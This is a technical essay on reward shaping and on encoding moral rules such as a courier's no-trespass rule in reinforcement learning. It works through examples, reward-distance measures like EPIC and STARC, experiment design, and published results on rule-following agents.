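A single agent can face a similar choice when several policies tie for best. Suppose two customers live three steps from the gate, one to the north and one to the south, and the courier can serve only one of them per trip. Each delivery earns a reward of 10, so either trip has a return of 8.1. Always going north, always going south and any mixture of the two are all optimal.

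Now suppose the designer guesses potentials of 10 and 11 for the two squares on the way north, slightly more than their true values of 9 and 10, and gives the southern squares none. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for going north passes 8.1 on the fourth trip north, peaks at 8.25 and then sinks back towards 8.1 without reaching it. The estimate for going south rises towards 8.1 from below. Once the northern estimate has passed 8.1, a courier that picks the higher estimate goes south only when it explores. If the potentials were on the southern side instead, it would end up going north only when it explored. With no potentials on either side, the courier tends to keep serving whichever customer it happened to serve more often at the start.

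The theorem holds here, since the courier does find an optimal policy. If the customers' turns matter, the designer has left something out of the reward, and shaping did not cause that omission. But a designer may have made the tie deliberately, to represent two acts that morality permits without requiring either. Training then produces an agent that nearly always does one of them, and the potential may determine which.

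A fairly simple remedy for this problem is to give the learner a bonus for random choices. Once it has converged, it serves the two customers equally often. This is more than Skalse and colleagues require of a "maximally supportive" optimal policy, which takes every optimal action with some probability. Shaping doesn't change the policy it converges to, so the choice of encoding no longer matters. However, the courier also enters the garden now and then, as it would under any soft policy.

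### What a neural network can represent

A table can store any set of values, but a neural network has to fit a function to them, and it may fit some functions better than others. Shaping changes the function the network has to learn, because it subtracts each state's potential from the Q-values there. With perfect potentials, the best action in every state has a Q-value of zero, which is about the easiest function to fit. A potential that changes sharply between neighbouring states may make the function harder to fit.

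A crude example shows that the effect can be permanent. Suppose the courier's program has to give the garden and the first street square the same value. At the gate, the two routes differ only in their immediate rewards. Under A, these are −8 for the garden and 0 for the street, and under C they are −8 and 8.1, so the courier obeys the rule. Under B, both are 0, so the program values the two routes equally however long it trains. B's rule works only if the garden square has a lower value than the street square, and this program can't represent that difference.

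Real networks rarely merge two places so completely, and the evidence about them is much less direct. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a discount factor of 1 in its shaping formula, while its learner mostly used 0.95. It tolerated this mismatch partly because deep Q-networks had no proven guarantee of reaching the optimal policy anyway, and partly because the mismatch seemed to make little difference in one of its tests. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid agents also used neural networks, and some of them never learned with a potential based on the shortest safe path, but nobody has traced those failures to the shape of the value function.

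In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that deep networks had inferred from expert demonstrations in simulated control tasks. In theory, a new agent trained on such a reward should match the expert. In their experiments it consistently fell short, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. They attribute this to modern methods improving the agent only a little between adjustments of the reward, so that nothing ensures the final reward can train a new agent from scratch. Combining several reward models, occasionally resetting the agent and using a more stable training objective helped considerably.

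They then searched for a potential that made retraining as fast as possible. It worked better than the value estimates of a well-trained agent, which theory would recommend as a potential. They suspect that those estimates are accurate only in states that a good agent visits, while a beginner needs guidance in all the others. These experiments show that a potential can greatly affect how a network trains in practice, but not that two equivalent encodings leave a network with permanently different habits, or that ease of representation would be the reason. This is plausible given the crude example, but still conjecture for large networks.

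### Acts, harms and a change in the risk

Suppose the garden rule exists to protect a flower bed, which the courier tramples on one crossing in ten. One designer deducts 8 for entering the garden. Another deducts 80 for trampling the flowers and nothing for a harmless crossing. The expected penalty is 8 in both cases, so the encodings are the same by the strictest of the earlier standards, which is equal expected reward for each action. No amount of training in this environment will separate them.

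Then the risk changes, perhaps because the owner plants more flowers or puts up a fence around them:

| Risk of trampling | Expected penalty (act / harm) | Garden return (act / harm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 / 0.8 | 1 / 8.2 |
| 10% | 8 / 8 | 1 / 1 |
| 50% | 8 / 40 | 1 / −31 |

At 50 percent, the couriers behave differently if roadworks close the street. The one with a penalty on the act goes through the garden for a return of 1, while the one with a penalty on the harm waits at the gate for a return of 0. At 1 percent, they behave differently even when the street is open. The garden now returns 8.2 to the courier with a penalty on the harm, compared with 8.1 for the street, so it trespasses. Neither encoding is always more cautious, and the two led to the same behavior in training only because of how the training environment happened to be set up.

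A courier that has finished learning and never updates its policy will keep to the street whatever happens to the flowers. The two encodings lead to different behavior when the courier trains again or makes a new plan.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For any set of expected rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some encoding that was equivalent in training produces exactly those rewards in the new environment. For example, a reward of 235 for trampling the flowers and a penalty of 35 for a harmless crossing also average −8 when the risk of trampling is 10 percent. When the risk is 50 percent, entering the garden has an expected reward of 100. No sensible designer would write that encoding, but a program that infers rewards from behaviour could arrive at it, because nothing in the training data rules it out. The theorem applies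 only to rewards that depend on where an action leads, since a reward that depends on the state and action alone cannot be shifted between outcomes.

Potential-based shaping still preserves the optimal policy after such changes, because the theorem behind it holds for any transition probabilities. The harm encoding and any potential-shaped version of it will therefore have the same optimal policies when the risk is 50 percent. But the program must keep computing the shaping reward from the state the agent actually reaches. Suppose it instead stores encoding C as a list of rewards for actions, with 8.1 for turning right at the gate. If roadworks then divert that turn around the block and back to the gate in two steps, the courier can collect 8.1 on every lap, for a discounted total of $8.1/(1-0.81) = 42.6$. If the reward were computed from the states, the courier would gain nothing by circling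 the block.

This problem arises constantly in inverse reinforcement learning. An expert's behaviour can't show whether the expert's reward includes shaping, so the program may build a potential into its rewards for particular actions, making those rewards correct only for the training environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces a method designed to recover rewards that remain useful when the dynamics change. It greatly outperformed earlier methods in the paper's tests of such changes.

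Later work has examined when that can succeed. The aim is a "disentangled" reward, which has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a condition for rewards that depend only on the state, with a discount factor close to 1: the matrix $P - I$ must have a rank one below the number of states, where $P$ contains the training environment's transition probabilities and $I$ is the identity matrix. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses more than one expert. One expert is enough to guarantee transfer to small changes in the dynamics, and two can guarantee transfer to any dynamics if the environments they act in differ enough.

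The flower bed shows why a second environment helps. Let $x$ be the reward for a crossing that tramples the flowers and $y$ the reward for a harmless one. Suppose the expert makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so that we can infer the expected reward for entering from its choices. With a 10 percent risk of trampling, we learn only that $0.1x + 0.9y = -8$, which fits every encoding above. With a 50 percent risk, we also learn the value of $0.5x + 0.5y$. If that is also −8, then both rewards are −8 and the rule is about the act. If it is −40, then $x$ is −80, $y$ is 0 and the rule is about the harm.

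A second environment with a risk of 11 percent would be of little use. An error of 0.1 in the expected reward there would change the estimated gap between $x$ and $y$ by 10, whereas the same error at a risk of 50 percent would change it by only 0.25. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore has the program choose the dynamics in which it next consults the expert. The paper judges the inferred reward by how far the resulting policy falls short in the worst of the environments where the agent might have to work.

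## Comparing encodings by experiment and choosing one

The act and harm encodings of the flower-bed rule lead to different behaviour once the risk changes, and a designer can work that out before training. Researchers have developed general measures for such comparisons, which compute a distance between two reward functions. This distance can't predict which encoding leads to fewer violations during training, because the calculation removes shaping and scaling before comparing the rewards.

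### What a distance between rewards can tell

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step replaces every reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the third by 1, so the change cancels, and the same happens for $s'$. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards, which doesn't depend on their scale. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

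Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of measures of the distance between reward functions in a given environment. A simple version starts with any fixed policy $\pi$. For each reward function $R$, it computes the value $V^\pi$ of each state under that policy and replaces the reward with the expected value of $R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$. It then scales each result to length 1 and measures the distance between them.

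Take the courier who can also go home, and let $\pi$ choose the street, the garden and home equally often. The three options return 8.1, 1 and 0 under A, B and C alike, and their average is 3.03. The adjusted rewards at the gate are therefore 5.07, −2.03 and −3.03 under all three encodings, and every other reward becomes 0. Here is how far other encodings are from A:

| Encoding | STARC distance from A |
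|---|---|
| B or C | 0 |
| A with every reward doubled | 0 |
| Penalty of 10 instead of 8 | 0.21 |
| Penalty of 100 instead of 8 | 1.03 |
| A with every sign reversed | 2 |

The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise it indicates how much a designer could lose by using one encoding instead of the other. Suppose a courier crosses the garden on 89 percent of trips and takes the street on the rest. With a penalty of 10, this policy is worth the same as always going home, so the courier seems to lose nothing by switching. With a penalty of 8, switching lowers the value by 1.78, which is 22 percent of the gap between the best policy and the worst. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss of this kind, as a share of that gap, stays within constant factors of the distance. In 49,152 pairs of rewards for random environments, their measure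 had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

EPIC is more useful when the environment may change. When the risk of trampling the flowers is 10 percent, the act and harm encodings have the same expected rewards, so the STARC distance between them is 0. The EPIC distance is positive, because EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues describe a similar pair of rewards on a small grid with a cliff. The two rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds, but different best routes if the agent may slip. Their EPIC distance is 0.27. Training an agent on the version of the grid where it can't slip would wrongly suggest that the two rewards were equivalent.

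The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions go into the calculation. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a "mirage", a spot that gave more reward than the goal. On transitions from an agent moving at random, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, because such an agent rarely reached the mirage. An agent trained on this reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward. Adding an expert's transitions to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40. Similarly, if nobody enters the garden in the sampled transitions, the distance can't reflect a difference in the trespass penalty.

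EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate there. EPIC can also mislead when the reward is hand-written, if the task ends. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists adding a constant to every reward as a change that EPIC ignores and that preserves the best policy. Adding a constant does preserve the best policy in endless tasks, but the trip ends, and adding 8 to all of A's rewards gives the earlier compliance bonus, which made waiting at the gate the best policy. If the code would also give a reward of 8 for a step onwards from the door, EPIC gives the two encodings a distance of 0. The designer should treat the end of the trip as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

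Estimates from samples can err in the other direction. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, though the true distance was 0. They suspect that noise always pushes the estimate up. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but comparing discounted returns trip by trip, as described earlier, is an easier way to check that B is a shaped version of A.

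Gleave and colleagues wanted to avoid judging a reward by training on it, because a bad result may mean the learner failed rather than that the reward was wrong. But a designer choosing between encodings A and B already knows they express the same rule, and needs to find out how the learner fails with each.

### A test that varies only the encoding

To compare encodings, the designer should hold everything else fixed: the algorithm and its step size, the initial Q-values or how the network's weights are initialized, the exploration schedule, and the number of training steps. If the designer retunes the step size for each encoding, the test compares combinations of encoding and step size, which may be useful but doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

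If the Q-values are stored in a table, the code can be checked by running both encodings with the same random numbers. Encoding A, with B's potentials added to its starting table, should produce exactly the same trips as B with a starting table of zeros. If the trips differ by more than rounding errors can explain, something other than the encoding has changed.

The program should count violations from a log of where the courier went. It can't use the rewards for this, since B gives 0 for stepping into the garden. Four measurements cover most of what a designer needs:

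- **Violations during training.** The average alone can mislead. With the learner that explored on 5 percent of trips, A led to 6.5 trespasses on average, but the median run had only one. Under B, the average was 57 and the median 51.
- **Time until compliance is stable.** The designer needs a definition before the test starts, such as the first trip after which the street stays the preferred route. The first trip after which the courier prefers the street isn't enough, because under A it sometimes goes back to the garden.
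- **Runs that end in a violating policy.** The designer should measure this with exploration switched off, so that occasional random trespasses don't count as a failure to learn the rule.
- **Conduct at several stopping points.** The best encoding at one point may not be the best at another.

For the same courier, we can calculate how often it would still prefer the garden if training stopped after a given number of trips:

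| Trips | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 99% | 3% |
| 50 | 5% | 54% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

A designer who tested only after 200 trips would probably conclude that the encodings were interchangeable, even though a test after ten trips would show nearly every courier under B trespassing.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose one encoding ends in a violating policy in 5 percent of runs and another in 22 percent. These were the failure rates that Chung and colleagues saw at their smallest and largest step sizes, so differences of this size do occur. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none, the designer needs this many runs per encoding:

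$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.135. The formula gives 62.2, so the test needs 63 runs per encoding. The formula uses an approximation that underestimates the number of runs a little when failures are rare, and an exact test would need about 74. Comparing all three pairs among A, B and C, with a correction for making three comparisons, raises the formula's 63 runs per encoding to 84.

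Many experiments use five or ten runs. An encoding that fails in 22 percent of runs will show no failures in 29 percent of five-run experiments and 8 percent of ten-run experiments. Even 63 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.6 percent.

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Telling a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one takes 435 runs per encoding. A designer who wants to show that two encodings can be swapped needs a different test, because failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few runs. If both encodings fail 5 percent of the time, about 326 runs of each give an 80 percent chance of showing that their failure rates are within 5 percentage points of each other.

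This is feasible for small agents. Neufeld and colleagues report that their largest feature-based Pac-Man runs, with 20 million steps, took about five hours on a single processor core. At that rate, comparing two encodings with 63 runs each would take 630 core-hours, or about ten hours on a 64-core machine. For a large language model, hundreds of full training runs are infeasible, and the designer would have to rely on smaller models and on theory.

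### What experiments on rule-following agents have found

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested two shaping schemes on agents that had to obey a safety rule. Their method trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the risk of ever breaking the rule. If the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, the backup policy chooses the action instead. A small automaton uses the agent's history to track how close the agent is to a violation.

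The agents moved on a 15-by-15 grid for 250 steps. At each step, there was a 10 percent chance that a random action replaced the chosen one. The agents earned 1 for each coloured square they reached. The rule required an agent entering a square marked B to stay there for one more step. The description of the shaping experiment lists 22 states for this rule's automaton, but the paper's description of the environment lists 4 and assigns 22 to a rule with a ten-step deadline, so it is unclear which rule the agents had to follow.

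Both schemes add $\gamma v(q') - v(q)$ to the backup policy's cost, where $v$ assigns a number to each state $q$ of the automaton. In the first scheme, $v$ rises as the automaton gets closer to a violation. In the second, called cycle-based shaping, $v$ is the number of steps the automaton needs to return to its starting state, and it is infinite once a violation has happened. The results were:

| Learner | First scheme | Cycle-based scheme |
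|---|---|---|
| Backup policy that overrides risky actions | Slightly unstable, ended with a suboptimal policy | More stable, reached the best policy |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty weight | Collapsed to a safe policy that earned nothing | Safer and better at the task |

The paper shows these results as learning curves, without numbers. In its main comparison, on the first rule, the average return was 22.0 for the backup method and 22.7 for the penalty learner, and the safety probability was 0.978 for the backup method and 0.949 for the penalty learner.

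Neither scheme clearly meets the theorem's conditions, so this is not a clear case of two invariant encodings with different results. The backup policy's costs are undiscounted until a violation occurs, while the shaping formula uses a $\gamma$ below 1. Every step spent in an automaton state with value $v$ therefore lowers the total cost by $(1-\gamma)v$. At a $\gamma$ of 0.99, spending 100 steps in states with a value of 5 lowers it by 5, so the agent gains by staying near a violation. The paper also doesn't discuss which potential applies when a run stops at 250 steps.

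The cycle-based scheme departs further from the theorem, because the agent can never recover an infinite potential. It effectively adds an unlimited penalty for breaking the rule, which may explain some of its success. The most suggestive result is the penalty learner's collapse under the first scheme. If that learner discounts costs in the ordinary way, the scheme would be invariant apart from the cut-off, and the collapse would come from learning rather than from a change in the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to how easily small changes in cost upset the balance between safety and reward in such learners.

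In their 2026 work on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues instead vary the size of the penalty, which changes how much weight the rule gets relative to the task. An earlier method calculated the smallest penalties that would enforce a strict order of priority among norms, but it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment. Strict priority can also have absurd results, such as a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because avoiding collisions comes before everything else.

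They therefore search for penalties by trial. In each trial, they train five policies with penalties between 50 and 5,000 and play 1,000 games with each policy. They then combine the game score with compliance, using a formula that gives each rank of norm ten times the weight of the rank below it. A search program uses the results to choose the next penalties. After 100 trials, they train 20 new policies with the best penalties to measure how well those penalties work, because the best result in 100 trials was probably due partly to luck.

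For a ban on eating ghosts, the search settled on a penalty of 1,637. A deep Q-network then ate 0.009 ghosts per game instead of 3.7, and its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. A second test added a conflicting norm with higher priority, which required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. They trained two kinds of learner with the same penalties:

| Learner | Games that broke the duty to eat a ghost | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
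|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a policy-gradient method | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| Deep Q-network | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |

The search had used PPO to choose these penalties. With PPO, they produced roughly the compromise the designers wanted, but with the same penalties the Q-network mostly followed the lower-priority norm and played badly. A designer therefore can't assume that penalties tuned for one algorithm will work for another.

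For the merchant who must not take wood, the search found different penalties from the earlier method, but training led to the same policy. This comes close to comparing two encodings with the same outcome, but it covers only the final policies, not the violations during training.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same learner on several policy-invariant encodings of one moral rule and counted the violations. The closest evidence is from the grid with lava, where one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials more than doubled the share of early runs in which the agent died. Avoiding lava isn't a moral rule, but the learner would face the same problem if the lava were replaced by somebody's garden and a moral rule forbade entering it.

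### Which encoding to choose

The designer should normally penalize a violation when it happens, as A does. The learner then receives the penalty when it makes the choice, and the penalty still counts if the run stops soon after or if the program credits actions only with their immediate reward. Anyone who reads the reward function can also see the rule. A later penalty makes sense when a violation is only discovered later, for example when the owner inspects the flower bed. Even then, shaping can move the penalty earlier if the state records enough information. For example, giving the garden a potential of −8.889 turns B back into A.

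C, which rewards the right choice in advance, led to the fewest trespasses for most stopping points. But it requires the designer to know the permitted route's approximate value, and with the wrong discount factor, it gave the courier no incentive to deliver. A seems the better default when the designer is unsure of the route's value, and C seems better when the designer has good estimates and has checked the returns.

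Matching the potentials to the starting values helps when the designer trusts the potential. If the potential might favour the forbidden route, as B's does, a small penalty per step is safer.

For a policy-gradient learner, the main choice is where to centre the rewards. The current policy's expected return is a good default baseline because it cancels the effect of shaping, though a learner that trains on old answers may need a slightly lower one. In a task that can end at different times, the designer should centre the returns and leave the per-step rewards unchanged.

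Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to settle on one standard form. They train an agent against an adversary that searches a set of plausible reward functions for the worst one. If two actions lead to the same state, only the difference between their rewards matters, but noise can make the adversary waste updates drifting among pairs with the same difference. Keeping one representative of each group, such as the pair centred on zero, led to higher returns in fewer training steps on their benchmarks. Centred this way, all three truth-and-lie encodings would become 0.5/−0.5. The experiments tested an adversary's search, so they don't show that an ordinary learner would gain as much.

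A report of the results should describe both the encoding and the algorithm. The description of the encoding should include the original rewards, the potential of every state (including end states and cut-offs) and the discount factor in the shaping formula. The description of the algorithm should include the starting values, the exploration schedule, the baseline, any clipping or normalisation, and the number of runs. Without the algorithm details, another designer could copy the penalties from the Pac-Man experiment exactly and still get an agent that breaks the more important norm in 41 percent of games.
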